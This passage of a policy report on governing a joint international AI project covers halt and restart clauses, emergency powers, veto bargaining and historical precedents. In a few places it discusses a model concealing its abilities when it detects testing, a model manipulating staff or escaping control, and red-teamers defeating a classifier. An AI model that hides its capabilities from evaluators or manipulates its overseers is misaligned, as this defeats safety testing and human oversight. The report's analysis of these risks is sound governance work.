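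Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, in which either each developer, the developers together, a shared auditor or a regulator decides whether to resume. They find the auditor version especially promising because one auditor would apply the same tests to every developer and be less biased than the developers. A joint project could give this role to a standing team of evaluators. But Alaga and Schuett expect developers to hesitate to give one auditor so much power, and governments might hesitate even more.

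Whether current tests are good enough to justify ending a halt depends on what a pass would prove. A failed test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a pass shows only that the evaluators did not find one. Suppose members think there is a 50% chance that a halted model is dangerous, and that the test passes 20% of dangerous models and fails 2% of safe ones. A pass would lower the chance of danger to 17%, and a failure would raise it to 98%.

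The test becomes much less useful if the model can tell it is being tested, because it may then behave well only for the evaluators. Alaga and Schuett listed this awareness among the dangerous abilities evaluators should look for. If concealment raised the share of dangerous models the test misses to 60%, a pass would lower the probability of danger only to 38%, while a failure would still raise it to 95%. Concealment therefore weakens the case for restarting after a pass far more than the case for staying stopped after a failure.

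Repeated testing causes a similar problem. If a dangerous model has an independent 20% chance of passing each test, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. A project that can retest without limit will usually pass eventually. Developers may also, deliberately or not, adjust a model to pass the test without making it safer.

Finke describes an experiment that shows how much a test result can depend on the number and persistence of the testers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), testers with strong incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but nobody succeeded on all of them. When an open challenge let more people try, several defeated the protection on all ten within five days. A restart rule based on the first result would have allowed the system's release despite this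 weakness.

Other kinds of evidence might eventually be stronger. Finke mentions mathematical proofs that a system cannot produce certain outputs, and methods that would explain a model's outputs by a complete list of the concepts it uses. But many developers consider provable safety out of reach, and interpretability researchers have not agreed on a precise version of the second method. Finke also notes that nobody has a definition of capability levels that would withstand attempts to evade it. For now, a failed test is a good reason to keep work stopped, but a pass should not restart it automatically.

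### Sample wording

A restart clause for nine members, any one of which can order a halt, might read:

When one member orders a halt, it lasts thirty days, and no vote may end it sooner. It continues after day 30 if at least two members renew it in writing, and after day 60 if at least three do. On day 90, and every ninety days after that, the halt ends unless at least five members vote to continue it. While the model fails any test in Annex B, work may resume only if eight members agree. The standing evaluators use the version of Annex B in force when the halt began, report within twenty-one days, and publish every result to all members. They may repeat a failed test only after the project has changed the model or its safeguards. If they do not report in time, the members treat the model as having failed, but for no more than thirty days. Work resumes at the scale the members had authorised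 before the halt, and a member may order another halt of the same run only on new evidence.

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "No vote may end it sooner" | Gives the objector time to investigate, even if the other eight disagree |
| "At least two", "at least three" | Ends most false halts early without a vote to restart |
| "Ends unless" | Puts the burden on those who want to stay stopped, so a deadlock cannot prolong the halt |
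| "Only if eight members agree" | Keeps a failed model stopped, but lets members override a faulty test against one objection |
| "In force when the halt began" | Prevents either side from adding or removing conditions during the dispute |
| "Only after the project has changed the model" | Limits retesting in the hope of a lucky pass |
| "For no more than thirty days" | Stops a member from prolonging a halt by obstructing the evaluators |
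| "At the scale that the members had authorised" | Prevents a restart from becoming an expansion |
| "Only on new evidence" | Prevents a member from renewing a halt under another name; the treaty must also name who decides what counts as new |

Paragraph 3 carries the most risk. With the error rates from the nine-member example, fewer than five members recognise the danger in 26.7% of dangerous runs. If the tests independently miss 20% of dangers, only 5.3% of dangerous runs resume. The true figure would be higher if members and evaluators relied on the same evidence, or if the model could hide what it can do. Members that consider the danger irreversible could change "five" to "three" in paragraph 3, but any three governments could then keep the run stopped for good.

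## Emergencies that need action within hours

Under the sample restart clause, when a member halts a run, no vote can end the halt for thirty days. This delay is useful if the danger comes from the run itself, but it could be disastrous if the halt also switched off an AI system that was defending hospitals against a cyberattack.

Stopping work is sometimes enough. If a model in training shows an alarming skill or tries to break out of its network, ending the run removes the danger or at least stops it growing. Stopping achieves little or does harm in other emergencies, such as when a thief has already copied the model's weights or a copy of the system is running on computers that the project does not control. Members then need to take other action, such as closing a connection, warning a company or keeping a service going. A consensus rule delays these actions, and a halt that covers all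 of the project's work can block them.

### When stopping is the remedy

No voting rule is faster than letting any single member order a halt, but the vote is only part of the delay. Someone also has to notice the problem, tell a government, find an official who can act and get the order to the engineers. The project's staff will usually notice first, so letting them pause a run themselves can save most of that time.

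*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an emergency pause procedure for a project run by the US government alone. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run through a single point of contact. Senior staff would take turns in that post and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the employee would have to justify the pause to the teams that monitor compliance and risk. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to extend the pause, and resuming training might require a supermajority.

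The proposal borrows a practice from other dangerous or exacting workplaces. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and many construction and manufacturing firms authorise employees to stop unsafe work. These examples show that an organisation can tolerate frequent small stops, but they are weaker evidence about stopping a training run that several governments are funding and watching.

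An employee with the power to pause a run could also use it for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, with the monitoring teams quickly reviewing each request. That might be too slow, because nobody can yet rule out a model escaping control within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore regards an immediate right to pause as the most cautious choice, with senior approval for anything longer than an hour. A joint project has more reason to fear sabotage, because a government could get one of its nationals on the staff to stop a run without openly ordering a halt. A saboteur would gain little if each pause lapsed after an hour unless a senior colleague from another member state confirmed it.

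In the same proposal, the US president could also order all training to stop at once, for example during a diplomatic crisis over the project. The president would have to go through the employee on duty, because the data centres would have no connection to outside networks and so no remote switch. Forethought's plan, by contrast, gives the leaders of every founding state access to a kill switch. A remote switch could let foreign governments halt training without relying on someone in the host country, even if the host refused to cooperate, but it would give attackers another way in.

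A joint project also has to warn several governments instead of one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that dates from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 it delivered each message to all its recipients at the same time. A joint project would need simultaneous delivery even more, since a government that heard an hour late might wonder what its partners had done in the meantime.

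A staff pause can then give members time to decide whether to halt a run. Once a senior colleague has confirmed the pause, it could last twenty-four hours, during which any member may turn it into a halt. If none does, the run resumes. This lets engineers stop a run quickly while governments still decide whether a long stop is justified.

### Acts that a halt cannot touch

A treaty that lets one member stop "all work" also lets that member stop repairs and defence. A list of protected acts avoids this. The list might include closing network connections, cancelling stolen passwords, repairing security flaws, preserving records, warning victims and running already released models for named essential services. Aarne and Petrie's fallback for chips, which would keep existing models running during a deadlock, applies the same principle.

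People who want to keep working during a halt may call their work defence. Engineers facing a cyberattack might argue, perhaps sincerely, that the best response is to train a stronger model. The list should therefore exclude all training and limit each protected service to roughly the computing power it used before the halt.

The case is harder if the member ordering the halt suspects the model that protects the hospitals, because an absolute exemption could then keep a dangerous model running. One solution is to let the member withdraw the exemption for a named model on twenty-four hours' notice, so that hospitals can switch to a backup. The notice period would not apply if the evaluators confirm that the model is causing harm. This works only if there is a backup, so a service should have to show that it can run for a day without the model before it joins the list of exempt services. Otherwise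 the project may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and cutting off patients' care.

### Letting a director act first

Delegation lets one official act at once and answer to the members later. The MIRI draft gives its thirty-day emergency power to the Director-General, who heads the technical body. The Director-General can change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that falls under monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research, but only if the change is urgent and inaction would pose a security risk.

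The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for moving AI chips. A state normally gives fourteen days' notice and waits for approval. In an emergency, it may move the chips first and report as soon as it can. The technical body then checks that the transfer happened as reported.

Anyone borrowing the thirty-day clause should tighten its wording. The draft does not say whether council members can use their general veto during that period. If they can, an emergency change may last only until the first objection. The clause also does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31.

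The clause allows limits to be loosened as well as tightened, and a model trained under a looser limit would still exist after that limit expired. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip, would need about a week for 10²² computing operations. At that rate, roughly 4,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's ban threshold, in the thirty days before the old limit returned. The draft would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve such a run first. A joint project that copied the emergency clause without the inspectors would lack that protection, so its director should be able to lower limits but never raise them.

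Even with better wording, this power would do little about a theft or an attack, because it changes rules rather than directing operations. A project needs a separate list of actions its director may take: disconnect a data centre, withdraw a released model, share technical details with a victim. Deputies from other member states should have the same powers, in case the director is unavailable, mistaken or complicit in the theft.

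### A trigger fixed in advance: sharing oil

Members can also agree in advance that certain events will trigger certain measures. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing states created in 1974 after an oil crisis, has the most detailed treaty of this kind. Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the amended text of its founding treaty, if the group loses 7% of its oil supply, every member must cut consumption by 7% and share the available oil. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A member that loses more than 7% of its own supply is entitled to oil from the others.

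The process begins when the agency's secretariat finds that such a loss has occurred or is likely. A committee of officials must meet within 48 hours and report within another 48. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, must meet within 48 hours of the report. The emergency measures then stand unless a special majority votes against them within another 48 hours. These steps take up to eight days, and members then have fifteen more to carry out the measures.

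The special majority is hard to reach. In the 2018 text, which covers 29 countries, at least 22 must vote to stop measures that apply to the whole group, and they must also hold 60% of votes weighted partly by oil consumption. Eight countries can therefore keep the measures in force. If the measures are for one country in difficulty, 26 countries must vote to stop them, so four can keep them in force.

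The measures also end by default when the secretariat finds that supplies have recovered, unless a special majority votes to keep them. A joint project could copy this by letting its evaluators' findings start and end emergency measures unless the members overrule them. Measures that the treaty does not list need unanimity, which would be a serious weakness in an unforeseen emergency.

The trigger has apparently never been used. According to the IEA's history of its first twenty years, neither the crisis of 1979–81 nor the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 cost the group 7% of its supply. Sweden lost more than 7% of its own supply in 1979 and made what was then the only formal request for help under the treaty. The board found too little support for activating the system and asked the secretariat to investigate. The secretariat blamed several factors, including severe weather, price controls and technical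 problems, and the shortage eased by other means.

Sweden's case shows that an automatic rule can fail at the first step, when the secretariat decides whether to make a finding. If it makes one, the measures go ahead unless opponents gather a large majority against them. Without a finding, the country in trouble can take its case to the board, but it then needs a majority in its favour.

Members later turned that nearly automatic step into a last resort without amending the treaty. According to a supplement to the history, also from the IEA, the board formally accepted in 1994 that the agency's Executive Director could decline to make a finding. In 1995 the board agreed that, even if a loss reached the threshold, it would normally consider releasing emergency stocks and restraining demand first.

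They had some reason to distrust the trigger. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that data errors and the lack of a way to settle price disputes cast serious doubt on whether the sharing system would work. During the Gulf crisis, the Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) called the 7% figure arbitrary and too loosely measured. "Loss of control" over an AI system would be even harder to measure. A usable trigger would have to be something instruments can detect, such as a large outgoing transfer from the servers that hold the weights.

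The agency's response to the Middle East war of 2026 followed the newer practice. The war began on 28 February and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed. In mid-March the IEA (2026) called the resulting supply disruption the largest in the history of the oil market. Governments held an extraordinary meeting on 10 March, and the next day the IEA (2026) announced that all 32 members had agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves. Neither the announcement nor the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* mentions the 7% trigger. *Oil security and emergency response* describes an assessment by the secretariat and consultations that should take a couple of days. It lists six collective actions since 1974, none of which activated the sharing system.

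Unanimous agreement can therefore be quick. Thirty-two governments reached it within a day of meeting, although this was eleven days after the war began. The decision was also unusually easy, since nearly all of them wanted more oil on the market and each could release its share at its own pace. By 15 October about 330 million barrels had reached the market and about 100 million were still to come, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That timetable may be fast enough for an oil shortage, but not for the theft in the next example, which takes only a few hours.

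### Inspections that go ahead unless members object

Under some arms treaties, a council must decide within hours or days whether inspectors may visit a suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within twelve hours to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default, so an inspection needs 30 yes votes from a council of 51. The MIRI draft names the chemical weapons procedure as its model but does not adopt its default of letting inspections proceed.

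Scaled to a project with nine members, the chemical weapons rule would require seven votes to stop an inspection, and the test-ban rule would require six to approve one. If a request arrives at night and only five governments answer before the deadline, the inspection goes ahead under the chemical weapons rule even if all five object, and fails under the test-ban rule even if all five approve. With a shorter deadline, more members will fail to answer, so the default outcome matters more.

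Nobody has carried out a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, and the test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so both procedures remain untested. The texts show that negotiators for many governments could accept a short deadline and a default in favour of action, but not whether a government would let inspectors into a sensitive site when the twelve hours were up. The lack of challenge inspections could mean that the threat of one deters cheating, or that governments find the procedure too provocative to use. A joint project should therefore rehearse its emergency procedure, including on nights and holidays, before relying on it.

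### One theft, hour by hour

Suppose an intruder with a stolen password is copying the weights of the project's best model to a server in a country outside the project. The copy takes ten hours, and a partial copy is useless. Monitoring software detects the intrusion after two hours, when 20% of the weights have been copied. The nine governments need eleven hours to agree on any measure, because they take four hours to assemble and the last delegation receives its instructions seven hours after that. The director can decide in one hour. If anyone closes the connection, the intruder takes two hours to find another.

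| Hours after the alarm | Consensus | Director may act | Automatic trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff alert nine governments; 20% copied | Staff alert the director; 20% copied | Software closes the connection at 20% |
| 1 | 30% copied | The director closes the connection at 30% | Still 20% |
| 2 | 40% copied | Still 30% | The intruder finds a second connection, which the trigger does not cover |
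| 3 | 50% copied | The intruder finds a second connection | 30% copied |
| 4 | Governments meet; 60% copied | The director closes it at 40% and cancels the password | 40% copied |
| 8 | The copy is complete | Still 40% | 80% copied |
| 10 | Governments are still waiting for one reply | Still 40% | The copy is complete |
| 11 | The last government agrees, too late | The director reports to the members | Governments are still discussing the second connection |

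The trigger acts fastest but cannot close the second connection, because nobody put it on the list. The director is slower but can respond to unexpected events. With both, the trigger closes the first connection at once and the director closes the second at hour 3, when 30% has been copied. These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the result. If copying took two days, consensus would be quick enough. If it took only twenty minutes, the director would also be too late, and only the trigger could help.

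If a frightened government had halted all of the project's work at hour 1, training would have stopped, but the intruder could have kept copying the weights, because copying a file doesn't require running the model. If a released model was also screening hospitals' network traffic for attacks, the halt would have ended that protection, so the sample restart clause needs an exception for protected acts.

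Automatic triggers will also go off by mistake. Suppose the software wrongly closes the connection once a week, for an hour each time, and stops one real theft every ten years. Over those ten years the mistakes add up to 520 hours without the connection, or about 22 days. The software is worth having if a theft would do at least that much harm, and few people would think the theft of a frontier model's weights less harmful than that. The calculation would be very different if each false alarm shut down a hospital service. Automatic action suits steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, while more disruptive steps need a person's judgment.

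The director should not be able to delete the project's own copy of the weights or break into the thief's server alone. Deleting the copy would be irreversible. Breaking in might recover the stolen weights, but the government of the country where the server is located could treat it as an attack by all nine members. The director should be able to ask that government for help and send it the evidence.

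### Whether emergency powers last

Critics of delegation fear that emergency powers will become permanent. A director who can act alone only in an emergency has a reason to declare emergencies too readily, and an AI project could give new cause for alarm every month. Small members have particular reason to worry if the largest member effectively chooses the director, because they could lose their say over the project without voting to give it up.

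Short terms and a narrow scope, which defenders cite as safeguards, only partly contain the danger. A thirty-day limit does little if the director can issue twelve such orders a year. The treaty should forbid a second order on the same facts without the members' approval, and it should cap the total number of days each year that emergency orders may be in force.

A fixed final deadline also helps keep an emergency exception temporary. Before the year 2000, when many feared that computers would fail, IEA members adopted a plan that let countries use oil they normally had to keep in reserve. Any country that fell below the required level had to try to restore it within three months of the plan's end and no later than 1 July 2000, so prolonging the plan would not prolong the exception past that date.

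Members can change the effect of even a narrowly worded emergency clause by reinterpreting it. The IEA's members changed how their trigger worked by agreeing on a new interpretation, although amending the treaty would have required unanimity. Their change made the emergency system less forceful, but a board that can interpret a director's duty as optional could also interpret a narrow power broadly. A joint project could guard against this by requiring the same majority to reinterpret the emergency clause as to amend it.

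Short terms have a cost, because some emergencies outlast them. Stolen weights remain dangerous for years, and a protective measure that lapses after thirty days may lapse just when members are deadlocked. The treaty can reduce this risk by separating the measure from the power that produced it. A lower limit on training could stay in force until the members changed it, while the director's authority to issue new orders ended on schedule. For nine members, the rules might be:

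| Act | Who may order it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Any technical employee | One hour, or twenty-four if a senior colleague from another member state confirms it; any member may then turn it into a halt |
| Close connections and cancel passwords | Monitoring software or the director | Seventy-two hours, unless five members end it sooner or extend it |
| Lower a training limit or withdraw a released model | The director | Until five members vote to reverse it, but not within the first seventy-two hours |
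| Keep a listed essential service running during a halt | Nobody needs to order it | As long as the halt, unless a member withdraws the exemption for a named model |
| Raise a limit, start training, delete weights or break into outside computers | Nobody, under emergency powers | Ordinary voting rules apply |

The objection is strongest for the third row, because a director with four allies among the nine could keep a restriction in place as long as even one of the other five did not vote against it. The director could slow the project for a long time this way but could not use the power to expand it.

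## Halting for leverage, and failing to halt when there is cause

A member may halt a training run to win concessions from its partners. If the halt does little harm to the member and a lot to its partners, the member can offer to lift it in return for money, chips or support on an unrelated matter. Members or staff may also see a danger and fail to halt the work for fear of unpopularity or retaliation. Drafters have to address both problems together, because a rule that makes halts less useful as threats often makes honest halts harder.

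### What a restart is worth

Suppose one of nine members orders a week's halt that would leave it 5 worse off and the other eight 100 worse off in total. If they reach a deal at once, work resumes and nobody bears these losses. The eight would pay up to 100 for such a deal, and the halting member would accept any payment, or even pay up to 5 itself. If the two sides split the 105 saved equally, each gains 52.5, so the eight pay the halting member 47.5.

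The price rises with the length of the halt. Under the sample restart clause, one member can keep work stopped for thirty days, and an equal split at the same weekly rates would bring that member about 204.

A member with no real safety concern loses only 5 if it holds out for the whole week and the others pay nothing. If the others will either pay 47.5 at once or never pay, holding out is worthwhile when the chance of payment is above about 10%. By refusing to pay, the other eight risk losing 100 to save 47.5.

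Patience also affects the price. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two sides take turns making offers, and each values a deal less the later it comes. When offers follow each other quickly, each side's share is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future. A halting member that discounts the future at half the rate of the other eight would get two-thirds of the 105, and so a payment of 65. One that discounts it at twice their rate would get a third, and so a payment of 30. A project with a rival close behind it is impatient, and so is a government that has promised voters a result before an election.

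If the same members will face each other again, paying also teaches the halting member that it can get paid for halting. Refusing costs the eight 52.5 more than paying this time, so it is worthwhile if it prevents at least two later halts of the same kind. But the halting member can build a reputation for less. Waiting out a week to prove that it does not bluff costs it only 5, and one later payment would be at least nine times that amount.

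Repetition deters extortion better when any member could be the next victim. If each of the nine members extorts 47.5 in turn and the other eight split each payment equally, every member receives 47.5 and pays 47.5. They gain nothing overall and lose whenever a deal comes late, so they have a reason to agree not to extort each other.

If several members can each keep the work stopped, the others must satisfy all of them. Suppose three members can each block a restart, and a halt costs each of them 5 a week and the other six 90 in total. Restarting would then save 105 a week. If the three and the bloc of six split that saving into four equal gains, each of the three receives a payment of 21.25, and the six pay 63.75 in all. Each holdout receives less than a lone holdout would, but the total paid is higher. Each also wants to settle last, because the six will pay the most when only one holdout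 remains. Work stays stopped if all three wait to be last, or if each demands 40, since the total of 120 exceeds the 90 the six would save.

If a halt lasts only while at least two members support it, and exactly two do, the other seven need to win over only one of them. The two compete to settle first, and may accept almost nothing in return. This is a strong argument for requiring a second member to prolong a halt, though it fails if the two have agreed to share what they get.

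A state that expects little profit from a model loses little by stopping it, so it has less reason to ignore a bad test result. Having little to lose from a delay is therefore not a sign of bad faith, and the member best placed to demand payment may also be the one most likely to give an honest warning.

### Veto players in theory and in the laboratory

Much of the research on this kind of bargaining starts from a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. Members have to divide a sum of money. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and all members vote on it. If enough accept, the game ends; otherwise, the sum shrinks and a new round begins.

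For example, three members might be dividing a sum that shrinks by 10% each time a proposal fails. If a proposal fails, each member expects a third of what is left, or 30% of the present sum. Under majority rule, the proposer therefore offers 30% to one of the others, nothing to the third, and keeps 70%. Under unanimity, it offers 30% to each of the others and keeps 40%. In theory the first proposal passes under either rule, so unanimity makes the division fairer without causing delay.

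The outcome is very different if only one member has a veto and the rule is otherwise a majority. Every proposal must then satisfy the veto player, while the other two compete for the remaining place in the winning pair. If δ is the fraction of the money that survives a failed round, solving the model for three members gives the veto player an expected share of

(2 − δ) / (6 − 5δ).

The veto player expects 43% of the money if a failed round destroys half of it, and 84% if a failed round destroys only 5%. Without the veto, it would expect a third. Urgency weakens the veto player in this model because delay shrinks its share of the money along with everybody else's. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) obtained an extreme version of the result, in which members without a veto earn nothing. It examined two ways to reduce veto power, setting a deadline for negotiations and adding more members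 without vetoes.

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, ran laboratory tests of three-member committees in which one member had a veto. Sung (2007), in *Essays on veto bargaining games*, describes two settings, an "urgent" one in which the money being divided shrank by 50% after each failed proposal and a "non-urgent" one in which it shrank by 5%. Veto players received larger shares than other members, whether they were proposing or responding. Committees with a veto player also took longer to agree, and members without a veto were more willing to compromise than the member with one.

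When every member of a joint project can block expansion, no member has this advantage over the others. Under unanimity, each of the three members in Baron and Ferejohn's model expects a one-third share. A universal veto gives a member more leverage than its partners only if delay harms it less than it harms them, as in the example of 5 and 100. A project in which one large state can block decisions but smaller states cannot is closer to the laboratory committee.

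Universal vetoes can still cause delay. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority rule with unanimity in an experiment with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. The students played fifteen times with changing partners. Under majority rule 87% of first-round proposals passed, against 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because three people must agree instead of two, but students also became tougher under unanimity. They rejected offers worth about what they should accept in theory 64% of the time, against 48% under majority rule.

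Students who rejected offers under unanimity gained very little by it. In 22 cases, a student voted against a proposal that was then randomly selected to count. The rejected offers averaged 28% of the money, and the next offers these students received averaged 32% of a smaller sum. In pounds, the average offer rose from £5.60 to £5.76, while each failed round cost the group £2.

The same experiment contains the best evidence for unanimity. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three-quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each of the three members at least 30%. Miller and Vanberg suggest that students under majority rule accepted poor offers because they feared being left out next time, and that a veto removed that fear.

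*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that larger groups failed to agree more often under both majority and unanimity rule, but that unanimity added no more delay in large groups than in small ones. This is mildly reassuring for a project of nine members, although the participants were students dividing cash, who did not answer to parliaments or hold secret test results.

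Delay can also be useful. In the experiments above, the money could only shrink. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) considers sums that may grow, and finds that a majority can settle too early because its members fear exclusion from a larger deal later. Members with vetoes can wait because they cannot be excluded. Delay could similarly benefit a project that might soon have better safety methods.

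A party with a veto can also gain leverage when concessions carry over from one dispute to the next. Nunnari, in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, studies a committee that repeatedly divides money, with each division standing until the members agree on a new one. A single veto player can refuse any change that reduces its share, so it keeps every gain and, in theory, eventually takes almost everything. Drafters can limit this by setting an expiry date on any payment that settles a dispute, so that it does not become the starting point for the next one.

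### The liberum veto

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, the liberum veto let a single deputy end a session of the Sejm, its parliament, and cancel everything the session had passed. Władysław Siciński was the first to break a session alone, in 1652, when he refused to let it run past its time limit. Many suspected he was acting for the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł. About a third of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Under Augustus III, who reigned for thirty years until 1763, only one session passed any.

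The veto had sincere defenders. Deputies carried instructions from local assemblies of nobles, and supporters argued that one honest man might have to stop a majority that the king had bought. But one deputy was much cheaper to buy than a majority. Magnates paid deputies to break up sessions, and so did foreign courts, including those of Russia, Prussia and France. The foreign courts often sought no concession from the Sejm, because a neighbour that could not raise taxes or pay for an army already suited them. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the veto. Reformers abolished it in May 1791, but by 1795 the country's neighbours had divided up the last of its territory.

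The Commonwealth's weakness had other causes besides the veto. The magnates who bought deputies would have had private armies and foreign friends under any voting rule, and nobles could escape the veto by forming a confederation, which decided by majority vote. The case is still a warning about outsiders. Suppose a rival state has a 5% chance of being able to bribe or pressure each member of a nine-member project. If any one member can halt the work, the rival has a 37% chance of being able to force a halt. If two must act together, the chance falls to 7%.

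### Turkey and Sweden

Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every existing member had to ratify their entry. Turkey objected that both countries restricted arms exports to it and sheltered supporters of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that the EU and the United States also list as terrorist. These complaints concerned how the applicants would behave as allies. The three governments signed a memorandum addressing the complaints in June. Sweden then changed its constitution and made taking part in a terrorist organisation a crime.

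Finland joined NATO in April 2023, but Turkey kept Sweden waiting and added demands that Sweden could not meet alone. In July, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called on the EU to open the way to Turkish membership. Turkey also wanted F-16 fighter jets from the United States. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's entry in January 2024, and within days the American government notified Congress of a $23 billion sale of the jets. Hungary ratified last, in February, three days after agreeing to buy four Swedish fighters. Sweden joined in March, almost 22 months after applying.

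Turkey's grievance about the PKK was probably sincere, and Sweden's new laws partly addressed it. Turkey's demands for jets and EU membership had little to do with Swedish conduct. A rule that required only a genuine concern would have allowed Turkey's objection. A better test is whether meeting the demand would remove the stated danger.

### Hungary and aid to Ukraine

The EU has responded to repeated vetoes partly by using procedures that don't allow them. Since 2022 its members had frozen the assets of Russia's central bank under sanctions that all 27 had to renew every six months, so any one of them could have released the money. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains how they removed this veto on 12 December 2025 by using a treaty article on economic emergencies, which requires only a qualified majority (a weighted supermajority of states). The assets now stay frozen by default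 until a qualified majority votes to release them.

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the step unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly stated on record that it should not set a precedent. Kreilinger adds that the article leaves out the European Parliament, and that countries deprived of one veto might use others more often. In a joint project, a majority can likewise answer extortion by reclassifying a decision, but members may then doubt their other protections.

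A week later, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. Hungary, with support from Slovakia and the Czech Republic, objected to joint borrowing itself. The other 24 member states met the objection by exempting the three from liability, according to the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets*. The package still required a change to the EU budget, which needed a unanimous vote.

In February 2026 Hungary used this remaining veto to demand the return of Russian oil, which had stopped reaching it through the Druzhba pipeline in late January after a Russian strike on a pumping station in Ukraine. Orbán blamed Ukraine for the continuing stoppage and said he would block the loan until the oil returned, as Sinico (2026) reports in *Hungary threatens veto of €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine*. Hungary already had its exemption, so the new demand did not concern the loan's terms.

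Waiting was much riskier for Ukraine than for Hungary. Orbán said Hungary's energy security was not at risk, having released 250,000 tonnes of oil reserves, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary to block €90bn EU loan for Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine could have run short of money as early as June, according to OSW's *Oil for a loan* (2026). The oil was flowing again on 22 April, and EU ambassadors approved the loan the same day.

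Ukraine may have been bargaining as well. OSW, a Polish research institute, notes that Ukraine refused to let outside observers assess the damaged station, and thinks Kyiv probably hoped to end the transit of Russian oil for good. Péter Magyar, who won Hungary's election that month, also wanted the oil, so Ukraine could no longer expect a better offer by waiting.

The change of government did not end the use of vetoes. In September Hungary made its support for Ukraine's EU membership conditional on laws protecting minority rights, according to Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026). This demand is closely related to the decision, because members are supposed to judge a candidate's laws. A summit on 27 November then failed to agree on a further loan of €45 billion. Twenty-four states could have approved the loan, but its financial guarantee needed all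 27. Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, gives the main positions:

| Government | Position in November 2026 | Objection or linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | The money is not really a loan, because repayment depends on Russian reparations that will never come | Objection |
| Hungary | Its budget is too weak to pay for more than humanitarian aid | Objection |
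| Czech Republic | It will not approve the loan until it recovers €3.2 billion that it would lose under the next EU budget | Linkage |
| Germany | It will not approve the EU's seven-year budget unless all 27 states join the loan | Linkage |

The majority can link issues too. Germany wanted the loan and threatened to hold up everybody's budget to make the holdouts pay, which Slovakia's prime minister called blackmail. According to Kommersant's *Венгрия не планирует участвовать в кредите ЕС для Украины* (2026), Magyar had suggested that 23, 24 or 25 states go ahead without Hungary, as they had the year before. The leaders planned to return to the question in mid-December.

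An exemption works for a loan because states that stay out can avoid the cost. It would not work for a training run that one member considers catastrophic, since that member would face the danger whether or not it took part.

### When people see a danger and stay silent

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that the authority to stop unsafe work can achieve little by itself. BP, which was drilling an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had stop-work policies. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out anyway, and the explosion on the rig killed eleven people.

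Hours earlier, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the well and watched to see if it rose again. It rose repeatedly in the drill pipe, a sign of a leak, while a second pipe showed no flow. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the difference and treated the test as a success. According to the presidential commission's chief counsel, an engineer onshore told a BP manager on the rig by phone that the two readings were inconsistent. The manager said he was satisfied, and the work continued.

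Fear may have played a part. The commission cited a survey of the rig's crew from the previous month in which 46% thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The well was also late and over budget. But the people who accepted the test seem to have believed the well had passed, so more courage would not have been enough without a rule, set beforehand, defining which readings counted as a failure. In 2013 American regulators made stop-work authority compulsory for offshore operators and required them to name one person with final authority over the work.

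The Piper Alpha fire in the North Sea is a purer case of hesitation. On 6 July 1988 an explosion set the platform alight, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms that shared its pipeline to the shore went on pumping oil, which fed the fire. The manager of one of them, Claymore, could see the fire and had the authority to stop production at once, but he waited about an hour. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that he was reluctant to take responsibility for the shutdown. A government watching a partner's data centre may find it equally hard to order an expensive stop on its own authority.

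Production-line cords suggest that people are more likely to use a power to halt when using it first brings help and when they are not expected to keep work moving regardless of faults. When a worker at a Toyota plant pulls the cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line usually stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors opened a joint factory in California and staffed it largely with people from a General Motors plant that had closed two years earlier. Many of these workers, who had been expected to keep the line moving at the old plant, stopped it at the new one when they found a fault.

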